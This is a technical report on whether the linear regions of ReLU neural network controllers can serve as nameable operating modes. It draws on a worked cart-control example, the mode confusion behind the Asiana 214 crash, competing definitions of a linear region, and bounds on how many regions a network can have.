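# Linear regions of ReLU network controllers as candidate operating modes

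## Why would anyone treat a network's linear regions as operating modes?

A linear region of a neural network is a set of inputs on which the whole network computes the same linear formula, a matrix times the input plus a constant. Networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs) divide their inputs into finitely many such regions. A machine controlled by one of these networks therefore follows one simple law in one region and usually a different law in the next. Engineers who design automation by hand also divide its behaviour into pieces, called operating modes, which they label on displays and train operators to tell apart. A learned controller comes with no list of modes, and its linear regions are obvious candidates.

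### Controllers made of ReLU neurons

A feedback controller repeatedly measures the state of a machine, called the plant, and computes a command from that state. For a cart on a track, the state might be position and velocity, and the command an acceleration. The plant and controller together form the closed loop, in which each command changes the state and the new state determines the next command. The simplest useful controller multiplies the state by a fixed table of numbers, called the gain matrix, and may add a constant offset. Mathematicians call this kind of formula affine.

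A neural network can replace that formula. Each hidden neuron computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The last layer combines the neurons' outputs into the command.

Some ReLU controllers are built to replace the optimiser in model predictive control, which finds each command by solving an optimisation problem over a short stretch of the future. Solving that problem at every sampling step is demanding for small on-board computers. *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (Li and You, 2026) analyses how large a ReLU network must be to replace the optimiser, and lists earlier uses of neural networks for this purpose in power converters, drones and robot arms. Other ReLU controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trial and error, guided by a reward. Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) trained controllers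 this way for simulated bodies that run, walk and swim in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

At any given state, each hidden neuron is either off, because z is negative and the output is zero, or on. Cohan and colleagues write 0 for off and 1 for on, and call the resulting string of digits for the whole network the activation pattern. A region is then a set of states that share one pattern and fill out some area or volume, as opposed to a mere line or point. (Other definitions exist, and they give different counts.)

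Fixing the pattern leaves an affine law, and the algebra is short. With one hidden layer, the network computes

u = V·ReLU(Wx + b) + c,

where x is the state, W and b hold the hidden neurons' weights and biases, and V and c belong to the output layer. Now put the zeros and ones of the pattern on the diagonal of a matrix D. For every state with that pattern, multiplying by D has the same effect as applying ReLU: the sums of the "on" neurons pass through and the others become zero. So

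u = V·D·(Wx + b) + c = (VDW)x + (VDb + c).

Neither of the last two brackets depends on x. The first is a gain matrix and the second is an offset, and together they define the region's local law. The derivation is similar for deeper networks. Robinson, Rasheed and San (2019), in *Dissecting Deep Neural Networks*, write every layer as a matrix, make the same substitution in each, and multiply the matrices into one.

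The regions also have simple shapes. A neuron in the first layer switches where its z equals zero, which is a straight line when the state has two components and a plane when it has three. Robinson and colleagues show that the boundary of a deeper neuron bends wherever it meets the boundary of an earlier one, because the deeper neuron's input is a different affine function of the state on each side. But within one pattern, every neuron contributes one linear inequality, so the region is a convex polyhedron. A network with N hidden neurons has at most 2^N patterns, and usually some of them occur for no input.

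### Modes, and what happens when a crew loses track of one

The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on certifying autopilots and autothrottles, *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), defines a mode as a system configuration that corresponds to one behaviour, or one set of behaviours, of the flight guidance system. This is a designer's definition; for an operator, a mode must also be a distinct way of behaving that the operator can name, recognise and use to predict what the machine will do. Mode confusion is a false belief about which mode the automation is in or what that mode will do. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a paper in NASA's technical archive, adds a third difficulty, predicting which mode comes next.

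*Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) describes mode confusion as a mismatch between a machine's observed behaviour and the user's mental model. In its toy example, the machine has four modes but the user's mental model has only three. For some input sequences, both give the same outputs, so the user has no reason to doubt the model. For another sequence, the model stops matching the machine at the second input, but the outputs don't differ until the fourth, so the user can't notice the mistake until then.

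Something similar happened on Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 that was too high on its approach to San Francisco on 6 July 2013. According to *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, a summary by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode called "flight level change speed" to descend faster. The airplane was below the altitude set on the autopilot, so the autopilot started a climb. The pilot disconnected it and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine thrust to keep a chosen speed, into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. The airplane struck a seawall, and three of the 291 passengers died.

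According to Cox, an investigator on the case, in *Automation exceptions and flight path management*, the levers stayed at idle for 70 seconds while the airspeed fell from 169 to 109 knots. The selected approach speed was 137 knots, and the airplane was below it for the last 28 seconds before a pilot pushed the throttles forward. The speed therefore became too low some 40 seconds after the mode change. The word HOLD appeared in green on a display in front of each pilot. All three told investigators that they had expected the autothrottle to engage by itself and keep the speed. On the 777 it does so in most circumstances, but not from HOLD, and many other 777 pilots the investigators interviewed did not know of this exception.

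The way out of HOLD was just as obscure. NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides from the board's meeting on the accident, records that the crew switched off each of the two flight directors, which display steering guidance, but never had both off at once. If they had, the autothrottle would have changed to a mode that controls airspeed. In NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the board traced the loss of automatic speed control to the pilot's "faulty mental model of the airplane's automation logic". It also blamed poor monitoring, a late decision to abandon the landing, inadequate training and fatigue, so mode confusion was one of several causes.

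Boeing deliberately designed HOLD as a mode, named it and displayed it. The current US certification rule, eCFR's *Flight guidance system*, requires an indication of the current mode, as well as armed modes (those waiting for a condition before they engage), transitions and reversions. Suppose instead that a single trained network computes the commands directly from the state. Its makers have a file of weights but no list of modes to display. The controller's behaviour may still change character from one set of states to another, with hard braking in some and gentle correction in others. *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, by Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, collects the questions that pilots ask when automation puzzles them, including "What is the computer doing?" and "What will it do next?", and no manual answers these for a controller with undeclared modes.

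### The proposal

The proposal is to read the missing list off the weights and treat each linear region as a mode. Its attraction is partly that the list involves no approximation. Inside a region the local law reproduces the network's command exactly, which a summary fitted to samples of the network's behaviour generally does not. The list is also finite, and software can compute it. García Soto and Prabhakar (2025), in *A Compositional Algorithm for Computing a Switched System Representation*, do this layer by layer and then attach the result to a plant. If the plant moves from x to Ax + Bu, and the network's law in region i is u = C_i·x + d_i, the closed loop in that region follows

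x⁺ = (A + B·C_i)x + B·d_i,

where x⁺ is the state one time step later. A system that changes between such update rules according to where its state lies is a switched affine system, and control theorists have studied these for decades. García Soto and Prabhakar expect the representation to make networks more interpretable too. Their experiments measure running time on random networks and illustrate a stability analysis, so on the human side this remains a hope.

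The idea has precedents in hand-designed control. Cohan and colleagues point to gain scheduling, in which an engineer prepares several simple laws and the controller switches between them as conditions change. Explicit model predictive control is an even closer precedent. It solves the optimisation problem in advance and stores the answer as a list of polyhedral regions with an affine law for each. *Efficient representation and approximation of model predictive control laws via deep learning* (2018) proves that ReLU networks of known size can represent any such list exactly, with two networks for each component of the command. *In Proximity of ReLU DNN, PWA Function, and Explicit MPC* (2020) bases its argument for ReLU controllers on the converse, that every ReLU network is a piecewise affine function on polyhedra. A ReLU controller and an explicit model predictive controller therefore have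 the same mathematical form.

We can conclude little about operators from the shared form. Li and You note that the number of regions in an explicit predictive controller grows exponentially with the prediction horizon. A computer looks up the right region, and nobody expects a person to learn them all. The FAA definition is also too broad to settle the question. A region fits it easily, with the activation pattern as the configuration and the local law as the behaviour, but so would any internal switch that affects the output.

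The modes would form a hybrid automaton, a finite graph of discrete modes, each with its own continuous dynamics. Each mode has an invariant, a condition on the state that must hold while the system stays there, and each transition has a guard, the condition under which the system may take it. Under the proposal, each region becomes one mode, and the boundaries between regions are used to define the guards.

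### A controller with three regions

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to see the proposal succeed. Take a cart on a frictionless track, with position x1 measured from a target and velocity x2. The command u is an acceleration, which the controller updates once per unit of time. Engineers call this plant a double integrator, since acceleration adds up to velocity and velocity to position:

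x1⁺ = x1 + x2 + 0.5u

x2⁺ = x2 + u

The controller combines the two measurements into one number, s = 0.5·x1 + x2, and computes

u = 1 − ReLU(s + 1) + ReLU(s − 1).

The first neuron is on when s is at least −1, and the second is on when s is at least 1. Below −1, both are off, so u = 1. Between −1 and 1, only the first neuron contributes, so u = 1 − (s + 1) = −s. From 1 upwards, both contribute, so u = 1 − (s + 1) + (s − 1) = −1. Substituting each law into the plant gives the closed loop for that region.

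| Pattern | States | Local law | Closed loop | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | s < −1 | u = 1 | x1⁺ = x1 + x2 + 0.5, x2⁺ = x2 + 1 | full positive command |
| 10 | −1 ≤ s < 1 | u = −s | x1⁺ = 0.75·x1 + 0.5·x2, x2⁺ = −0.5·x1 | proportional command |
| 11 | s ≥ 1 | u = −1 | x1⁺ = x1 + x2 − 0.5, x2⁺ = x2 − 1 | full negative command |

Two neurons have four on/off patterns, but the fourth, 01, cannot occur because it requires the first neuron to be off (s < −1) and the second to be on (s ≥ 1). The weights still define a control law for it, u = 1 + (s − 1) = s, which is the proportional command with its sign reversed and would make the closed loop unstable. Anyone who listed all four patterns without checking which ones occur would report a dangerous mode that the controller does not have.

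The three real regions fit their names, so here the regions and the nameable modes coincide. When the cart starts at rest 10 units from the target, the controller gives full negative command for three steps, which sends the cart towards the target at speed 3. It then gives proportional command for one step and full positive command for three, which brakes the cart as it passes the target and turns it back. From there the proportional law brings it to rest at the target. An operator who could see s on a dial with marks at −1 and 1 would know the current mode and could say what the controller was about to do.

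They coincide because both neurons compute the same s, so their boundaries are parallel lines. If the second neuron is changed slightly to use 0.6·x1 + x2 instead of s, the lines cross at position 20 and velocity −11, and the pattern 01 does occur in a wedge of states beyond the crossing. At position 30 and velocity −16.5, for instance, the command is 1.5, while the original controller never exceeds 1. An operator who had learned the three modes would have no name for the controller's behavior in that wedge. Ordinary training does nothing to keep boundaries parallel.

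## What exactly counts as one region?

The cart controller has three regions under every definition in common use. For other networks, the number of regions can depend on the definition, and researchers use several. Two papers from the spring of 2026, for example, define "linear region" differently. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) uses the term for a set of inputs with one activation pattern. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) uses it for a maximal connected set on which the function follows a single affine formula, and such a set may contain several patterns. Anyone who wants a list of modes therefore has to choose a definition.

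### Six definitions

In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) sorted 22 papers by how they define a linear region and found six definitions that are not equivalent. None of the six definitions is used in more than seven of the papers.

| Count | Name | What counts as one region | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | activation region | all inputs with one activation pattern, even if they form only a line or a point | the weights |
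| R2 | proper activation region | an activation region that is full-dimensional, meaning that it fills an area or a volume | the weights |
| R3 | convex region | one polyhedron, when the fewest possible polyhedra divide the input space face to face with one affine formula on each | the function only |
| R4 | open connected region | a largest connected set with one affine formula, boundary excluded | the function only |
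| R5 | closed connected region | a largest connected full-dimensional set with one affine formula, boundary included | the function only |
| R6 | affine region | the largest full-dimensional set with one affine formula, connected or not | the function only |

In this report, "region" without an adjective means a proper activation region. Papers differ in their names for regions as well as their definitions. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) use "activation region" for what Stargalla and colleagues call a proper activation region. Hanin and Rolnick require every neuron's z to be strictly positive or strictly negative, so their count excludes lines and points.

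For any ReLU network the six counts (all of them hard to compute exactly, as Stargalla and colleagues also prove) stand in a fixed order:

R6 ≤ R5 ≤ R4 ≤ R3 ≤ R2 ≤ R1

Every proper activation region is an activation region, so R2 ≤ R1. The proper activation regions divide the input space into polyhedra with one formula on each, and R3 is the smallest number of polyhedra that can do this, so R3 ≤ R2. The interior of each convex region lies inside one open connected region, so R4 ≤ R3. Including boundaries can join connected sets but never split them, and no longer requiring connectedness can only join more, so neither change can increase the count.

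In one of the paper's own examples, R1, R2, R3 and R4 all differ. A network with two hidden layers of three neurons computes the function max(−y, min(0, −x)), which equals 0 in the upper left quarter of the plane, −x in a wedge between the vertical axis and the diagonal, and −y everywhere else. Each of the three formulas applies on one connected set, so R6, R5 and R4 are all 3. The set for −y is not convex because it has a corner of 225 degrees. One cut divides it into two convex sets, so R3 is 4. The cut can run from the corner in many directions, so the number of convex regions in a network is well defined even though the regions themselves often are not. The neurons divide the plane into five full-dimensional sets, and two more activation patterns occur only along the two halves of the horizontal axis, so R2 is 5 and R1 is 7.

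R4 and R5 differ in more unusual cases, such as the function min(y, max(−1, −x), max(3 − 2x, −x)). This function equals −x on two separate patches of the plane and along a line segment that joins them. The patches are two open regions, but the segment connects them into one closed region. For a machine, this seems a good reason not to count closed regions, because the state would have to travel exactly along the segment to get from one patch to the other without coming under a different law.

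It is less clear whether an affine region should count once when its parts lie far apart. *On the number of regions of piecewise linear neural networks* (Goujon, Etemadi and Unser, 2024) uses the function ReLU(min(x + 1, 1 − x)), which rises from zero to a peak at x = 0 and falls back to zero. It has three affine regions but four connected ones, because the zero region has two separate parts. A controller of this shape would do nothing on the far left or the far right. An operator would probably call both "idle", unless it matters which side the machine is idling on.

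Each of the four counts that depend only on the function limits how large the others can be. Stargalla and colleagues cite a proof that R3 is at most the factorial of R6, so a function with three affine regions has at most six convex regions. The function does not limit the number of activation regions in this way.

### Four extra neurons and the same control law

Add four hidden neurons to the cart controller: ReLU(s), ReLU(−s), ReLU(s − 0.5) and ReLU(0.5 − s). Give them the output weights +1, −1, −1 and +1, and lower the output bias from 1 to 0.5. The controller now computes

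u = 0.5 − ReLU(s + 1) + ReLU(s − 1) + ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) − ReLU(s − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − s).

For any s, ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) = s and −ReLU(s − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − s) = 0.5 − s. The four neurons therefore add s + (0.5 − s) = 0.5 at every state. The lower bias cancels this 0.5, so the command is unchanged.

The new neurons still switch on or off at s = 0 and s = 0.5, and each switch changes the activation pattern. The digits below follow the order of the neurons in the formula, and a neuron with z = 0 counts as off.

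| States | Pattern | Shape | Formula read off the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| s ≤ −1 | 000101 | half-plane | u = 1 |
| −1 < s < 0 | 100101 | strip | u = −s |
| s = 0 | 100001 | line | u = −2s |
| 0 < s < 0.5 | 101001 | strip | u = −s |
| s = 0.5 | 101000 | line | u = −0.5 |
| 0.5 < s ≤ 1 | 101010 | strip | u = −s |
| s > 1 | 111010 | half-plane | u = −1 |

There are seven activation regions, five of them full-dimensional. The affine regions are still the original three, because the strips between −1 and 1 all have the law u = −s, and the convex and connected counts are also three. Another four neurons of the same kind, switching at two other values of s, would raise the number of activation regions to eleven and the number of full-dimensional ones to seven without affecting the cart.

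The two lines in the table can also lead to a wrong gain matrix. At s = 0 both ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s) are off, so the pattern lacks the term s that one or the other supplies everywhere else, and its formula is u = −2s. This formula matches the true law only on the line itself, but the target, where the cart comes to rest, lies on that line. An engineer who read the gain matrix from the pattern at the target would get twice the real gain and analyse a law under which the cart never settles (its velocity ends up changing sign at every step). Full-dimensional regions avoid this problem because only one affine formula can match the law on a set that fills an area.

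Activation patterns can flicker. When the cart starts at rest 10 units from the target, as before, it takes its last braking step and stays under the proportional law from then on. But s changes sign every four or five steps as the cart spirals in towards the target. A display driven by the activation pattern would therefore keep alternating between 100101 and 101001, showing an operator mode changes even though the control law had not changed.

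For networks with one hidden layer, Stargalla and colleagues give a test that finds such empty boundaries. The test considers all the neurons that switch at the same line and adds up how much each changes the slope of the output as the state crosses it. As s increases through 0, ReLU(s) switches on and adds 1 to the slope, while ReLU(−s), which has an output weight of −1, switches off and removes a slope of 1. The total change is zero, so the boundary has no effect on the command. The same happens at s = 0.5. At s = −1 only one neuron switches and the slope changes by −1, so the boundary is real.

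Two controllers that give identical commands in every state can therefore have different activation regions, so a list of modes is ambiguous unless it states which definition of a region it uses. The padded cart controller has seven, five or three modes, depending on the definition. Merging regions whose laws are similar but not exactly equal is a separate operation.

### How contrived is the example?

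The padding is fairly contrived because it relies on neurons cancelling exactly, which is unlikely to happen when a training algorithm adjusts real-valued weights. Hanin and Rolnick prove that for generic weights, meaning all weights except special coincidences, most activation regions have slopes that differ from one another. The number of proper activation regions is then very similar to the number of open connected regions.

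They also describe an exception that does not depend on coincidence. Wherever every neuron in some layer is off, the output is constant, and boundaries created by earlier neurons do not affect it. In *Estimation and Comparison of Linear Regions for ReLU Networks*, Wang gives an example of a small network with seven activation regions. The output is zero in three adjoining regions, so Wang merges them and counts five linear regions. In a controller, these would be states where the command stays fixed while the activation pattern changes.

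The definitions are easy to mix up. Wang meant to compute closed connected regions by listing the activation regions and then joining those that touch and share a formula. Stargalla and colleagues point out that this procedure can't do so, because a closed region may contain a stray line segment that no union of activation regions reproduces. Their repaired version joins two proper activation regions only if they share a full stretch of boundary (a line segment in the plane, a patch of surface in space), and it produces the open connected regions. Applied to the padded cart controller, it reduces five regions to three.

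A deeper network can also contain a boundary that is free to move. Consider one neuron feeding another:

ReLU(ReLU(s + t) − (1 + t)).

For every t above −1 this equals ReLU(s − 1). The inner neuron switches at s = −t, which can be any value below 1, and the output is the same wherever it switches. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, work out when this happens in networks with two hidden layers. If the first hidden layer has no more neurons than the network has inputs, the condition for generic weights is that every second-layer neuron has a positive weight on the neuron in question, negative weights on all the other first-layer neurons and a negative bias. With signs chosen at random, the chance that any first-layer neuron meets this condition is 1 in 32 for two neurons per layer and about 1 in 260,000 for four.

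They also prove that if every first-layer boundary passes through some state where a second-layer neuron is on, then any other generic weights in the same architecture that compute the same function produce exactly the same regions. For these networks, the list of regions is therefore a property of the function.

Redundancy is common in deeper randomly initialised networks, but it doesn't always make their regions ambiguous. In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) estimated how often such networks have "hidden symmetries", ways of changing the weights without changing the function, other than by reordering or rescaling neurons. They drew 5,000 networks for each architecture. With three hidden layers, 25%, 48% and 66% of the networks had no hidden symmetries at widths of 5, 10 and 15. With five hidden layers, the figures were 1%, 3% and 5%. Some hidden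 symmetries don't move any region boundaries. For example, if two connected neurons are never on at the same time, a small change to the weight between them leaves every region where it was. The share of networks with hidden symmetries is therefore only a rough upper limit on the share with ambiguous regions, which could be much smaller.

Reordering neurons changes the labels but not the function. If the two neurons of the original cart controller swap places, the pattern for the proportional command changes from 10 to 01, so a pattern is a poor permanent name for a mode. A guarantee within one architecture also doesn't help when the architecture changes. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that networks of different architectures can compute the same function, a possibility studied in work on pruning and compression. An engineer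 who compressed the padded cart controller back to two neurons would cut its regions from five to three, but an operator would see no difference in the cart's motion.

### From the network to the machine

Stargalla and colleagues define regions for a network with one output and no limits on its input. A controller usually has several outputs, and the physical machine it is attached to limits its inputs, so its designer must also decide how the outputs and input limits affect what counts as one region.

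One decision is which states to consider. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) counts only the regions that occur within a bounded domain, which is sensible for machines. The altered cart controller with crossing boundaries had a fourth pattern only at positions beyond 20, so if the track ends 15 units from the target, that pattern is not a mode of that cart.

With several outputs, the function-based definitions need a rule for combining them. Activation regions don't, because the outputs share the same hidden neurons. Goujon and colleagues require one affine formula for the whole output vector, which amounts to overlaying the divisions for the individual outputs. If a vehicle's steering and braking commands each have three convex regions, the combination can have as many as 3 × 3 = 9 regions when the state has two or more components, but at most 5 when it has only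 one. A designer could also keep the outputs separate and display one of three steering modes next to one of three braking modes. Similarly, the autopilot and autothrottle of the Boeing 777 in the Asiana accident each had a mode of its own. Separate lists are shorter, but the operator then has to work out what a combination will do.

Clipping is easy to overlook. Motors and valves have limits, and a command beyond the limit has the same effect as the limit itself. The cart controller is just u = −s clipped to the range from −1 to 1. A controller that computed u = −s with no hidden neurons would have a single region. If its motor could deliver at most 1 unit of acceleration in either direction, it would move the cart exactly as the two-neuron network with three regions does, but the modes would come from the motor's limits instead of the network.

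To catch them, an engineer can write the limit as one more layer of the network, because

clip(v) = −1 + ReLU(v + 1) − ReLU(v − 1).

The framework of Goujon and colleagues can include clipping as the last layer, since that layer can be any continuous piecewise linear function. Clipping creates some boundaries and makes others irrelevant. If the two-neuron controller's motor can deliver only 0.5, the command reaches its limits at s = −0.5 and s = 0.5, and the old boundaries at −1 and 1 no longer affect the cart. With the clipping layer, the network has five proper activation regions and three affine regions.

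Some controllers choose from a fixed set of actions. The network scores each action, and the controller takes the one with the highest score. Inside one region all the scores are affine, so any two of them tie along a flat boundary, and each action is chosen on a convex part of the region. A region therefore splits into at most as many parts as there are actions. For example, suppose the cart can push forward, with score −s, coast, with score 0.5, or push back, with score s. These scores need no hidden neurons, so the network has one region, but the cart has three behaviours. It pushes forward when s is below −0.5, coasts when s is between −0.5 and 0.5, and pushes back when s is above 0.5. Conversely, the same action can have the highest score across many regions, even though the formulas for the scores change. The six definitions assume that the command is a continuous function, but here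 it jumps from one action to another. The natural counterpart of the affine regions is a list with one entry for each action that is ever chosen.

The plant may have pieces of its own. Suppose it follows x⁺ = A_j·x + B_j·u + c_j while the state is in cell j, and the network's law in region i is u = C_i·x + d_i. Where the cell and the region overlap, the closed loop follows

x⁺ = (A_j + B_j·C_i)x + B_j·d_i + c_j.

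A spring buffer on the track beyond position 5 would split the cart's dynamics into two cells. The line at position 5 crosses all three of the controller's regions, so the closed loop would have six pieces, although the controller's law is the same on both sides of that line. The plant can also make pieces alike. In a cell where the command has no effect, for instance because a clutch has disconnected the motor, B_j is zero and the terms with C_i and d_i vanish. The machine then follows the same law throughout that cell, even if the network moves from one region to another.

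## How many regions can a controller have, and how many does a trained one have?

A list of modes helps an operator only if it is short enough to learn, so the proposal depends on how many regions a controller has. The loosest upper limit is the number of conceivable activation patterns, which is 2^N for N neurons, or about 1.8 × 10^19 for 64 neurons. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) states this limit for ReLU networks of any depth. The limit is usually far too high. The padded cart controller, for example, has six neurons and therefore 64 conceivable patterns, but only five regions.

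### One hidden layer

Most of the patterns are geometrically impossible. With one hidden layer, the regions are the pieces into which the neurons' flat boundaries (hyperplanes) cut the input space. Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks*, count the pieces in the plane by adding lines one at a time. If a new line crosses each of m existing lines at a different point, the crossings divide it into m + 1 stretches. Each stretch cuts one existing region in two, so the new line adds m + 1 regions, and the total goes 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on.

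The argument also works for more inputs. With d inputs, the new hyperplane is itself a space of d − 1 dimensions, and the m older hyperplanes cut it into pieces. Each of those pieces splits one region. If r(m, d) is the largest number of regions that m hyperplanes can make in d dimensions, then

r(m + 1, d) = r(m, d) + r(m, d − 1),

starting from r(0, d) = 1 and r(m, 0) = 1. Pascal's triangle grows by the same rule, and the solution is

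r(N, d) = C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, d),

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j neurons out of N. When N is much larger than d, the last term dominates and the sum is close to N^d/d!. When d is at least N, the sum is 2^N and every pattern can occur.

| Neurons N | Inputs d | Patterns, 2^N | Regions, r(N, d) | N^d/d! |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 65,536 | 137 | 128 |
| 64 | 4 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 679,121 | 699,051 |
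| 128 | 4 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 11,017,633 | 11,184,811 |

A network with one hidden layer normally has exactly r(N, d) regions over the whole input space, which is the maximum. Its hyperplanes reach this maximum whenever they are in general position, which in the plane means that no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point. Goujon and colleagues note that randomly drawn hyperplanes are almost certain to satisfy this condition. Training moves the boundaries and so changes the regions' shapes and laws, but the number of regions stays the same as long as the hyperplanes are still in general position.

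The original cart controller has three regions instead of r(2, 2) = 4 because its two boundaries are parallel. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) proves a limit that covers such cases by replacing d with the rank of the first layer's weight matrix, which is the number of independent combinations of the inputs that the neurons use. Both cart neurons use the same combination, s, so the rank is 1 and the limit is r(2, 1) = 3.

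### The most that depth can do

In a deeper network, one boundary can appear in many places at once. Take a single input x and two neurons that together compute

ReLU(2x) − ReLU(4x − 2).

This rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Two values of x equally far from the midpoint give the same result, as if someone had folded the interval in half. If the next layer applies the same formula to that result, the output rises and falls twice, once in each half. Every further layer doubles the number of linear pieces. Ten such layers use 20 neurons and produce 1,024 pieces between 0 and 1, while a single layer of 20 neurons can produce at most 21.

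Montúfar and colleagues extend the folding to any number of inputs by giving each input its own group of neurons. For L hidden layers with n_1, …, n_L neurons, and at least d neurons in each layer, they prove that some choice of weights yields at least

⌊n_1/d⌋^d × … × ⌊n_(L−1)/d⌋^d × r(n_L, d)

regions, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With two inputs and four layers of 16 neurons, this comes to 35,913,728. One layer of 64 neurons has only 2,081. Serra and colleagues improved the construction by adding one more fold per input in each layer, which raises the figure for the same network to 72,807,417.

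The folding doesn't require finely tuned weights. *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions* (Nakahara, Kobayashi and Matsushima, 2025) proves that the maximum still grows exponentially with depth when every weight and bias must be −1, 0 or 1. Montúfar and colleagues also note that small changes to the weights never destroy a region, so random weights have some chance, possibly a very small one, of producing this many regions. But the regions in the construction are copies of one another, so a controller built this way would repeat one pattern of commands across its range, which is an unusual requirement for a machine.

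An upper limit for deep networks has to take account of what each layer loses. Inside one region of the earlier layers, the neurons of the next layer switch at ordinary hyperplanes. If only k neurons of an earlier layer are on there, though, the signal passing through has at most k dimensions, and the later neurons can cut the region into at most as many pieces as they could make in k dimensions. If a whole layer is off, later layers can't split the region at all. Serra and colleagues turn this into the bound

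Σ C(n_1, j_1) × C(n_2, j_2) × … × C(n_L, j_L),

where the sum runs over all whole numbers j_l that are at most d, at most n_l, and at most n_k − j_k for every earlier layer k. The last condition expresses the lost dimensions, with j_k standing for the neurons that are off in layer k.

For the network with two inputs and four layers of 16 neurons, the upper bound is 137^4, or about 352 million, so the true maximum lies between 73 million and 352 million. For a single input and at least three neurons in every layer, Serra and colleagues find that the maximum is exactly the product of n_l + 1 over all layers.

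The order of the layers also affects the maximum number of regions. With four inputs, a layer of twelve neurons followed by a layer of four can have at most 12,704 regions. In the reverse order the limit is 2,517, the same as for one layer of 16, because the narrow first layer restricts the second. Serra and colleagues saw a similar asymmetry in small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. A designer who wants fewer regions could therefore make the first layer narrow, although very narrow layers reduced accuracy in those experiments.

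### How many a typical network has

Almost no network comes near these maxima. Hanin and Rolnick studied the average number of regions when the weights are random, as they are at the start of training. They prove that when N is at least d, the expected number in a large enough cube of inputs, divided by the volume of the cube, is at most

(T·N)^d/d!,

where T depends on the sizes of the network's slopes and on how the biases are spread. The number of layers doesn't appear in the formula, and can matter only through T.

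The case of one input shows why. A region ends where some neuron's z crosses zero. For one neuron to create many boundaries, its z has to go up and down many times, and the bias has to be set so that most of those swings cross zero. That takes either very steep slopes or careful coordination between the layers, and random weights usually provide neither. Each neuron therefore adds a roughly constant number of boundaries along a line, whichever layer it is in. Hanin and Rolnick proved this one-dimensional result in an earlier paper, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019). The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) adds that in some of their experiments shallow networks had slightly more regions than deep ones.

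The theorem assumes that the weights have a continuous probability distribution and that the biases still have one once the weights are known. The slopes of every neuron's z must also stay moderate on average, and the biases must not bunch too tightly. No two connections may share a weight, which excludes convolutional networks. Sensible initialisation meets these conditions, except that many programs start all biases at zero, which Hanin and Rolnick show only lowers the count. Training is a bigger concern. The theorem allows the weights to be correlated, as they are after training, but nothing guarantees that the slopes stay moderate, and T could grow.

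Hanin and Rolnick also estimate the total over the whole input space at about N^d/d! for any depth, with no T. They base this on a heuristic argument and on experiments in which they trained networks on images of handwritten digits and counted the regions in two-dimensional slices of the input space that pass through the images. The counts started near N²/2, dipped a little, recovered and never grew exponentially. For the network with two inputs and four layers of 16, the estimate is 2,048, about 1/35,000 of the number of regions in Serra and colleagues' construction.

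Depth doesn't change the mean number of regions, but Hanin and Rolnick expect it to increase the spread, though they didn't prove this. If they are right, the average is a less reliable guide to any single deep network. N^d/d! is still the best simple estimate for a controller that nobody has examined yet.

### Inputs matter more than neurons

The number of inputs is the exponent in N^d/d!. A layer of 64 neurons has 65 regions with one input, 2,081 with two, 679,121 with four and about 5.1 billion with eight. Doubling the neurons multiplies the count by only about 2^d, which is 16 for four inputs.

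*Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* draws the same distinction for verifying a controller. For one hidden layer, its algorithm goes through the regions and solves small optimisation problems in each, so the running time grows polynomially with the number of neurons but exponentially with the number of inputs. A large network with three inputs can therefore be much easier to verify than a small one with twenty.

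Locomotion controllers have too many regions to list. HalfCheetah and Walker2d, two simulated bodies common in reinforcement learning research, each supply 17 numbers to the controller. Suppose the controller has 128 hidden neurons, for instance two layers of 64, which is a small network for this task. With all 128 neurons in one layer, r(128, 17) is about 7 × 10^20. (The approximation N^17/17! gives 1.9 × 10^21, which is too high because 128 isn't much larger than 17.) Since depth makes little difference on average, the two-layer network should have roughly as many regions. A computer that listed a billion regions per second would need about 23,000 years to list them all.

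This total covers all of 17-dimensional space, including joint angles and speeds that the body can never reach. Limiting the count to an operating domain helps because Hanin and Rolnick's bound is proportional to volume. Halving the range of each of the d inputs divides the bound by 2^d, as long as the cube stays large enough for the theorem to apply. The divisor is 16 for four inputs and 131,072 for 17, but dividing 7 × 10^20 by 131,072 still leaves more than 10^15.

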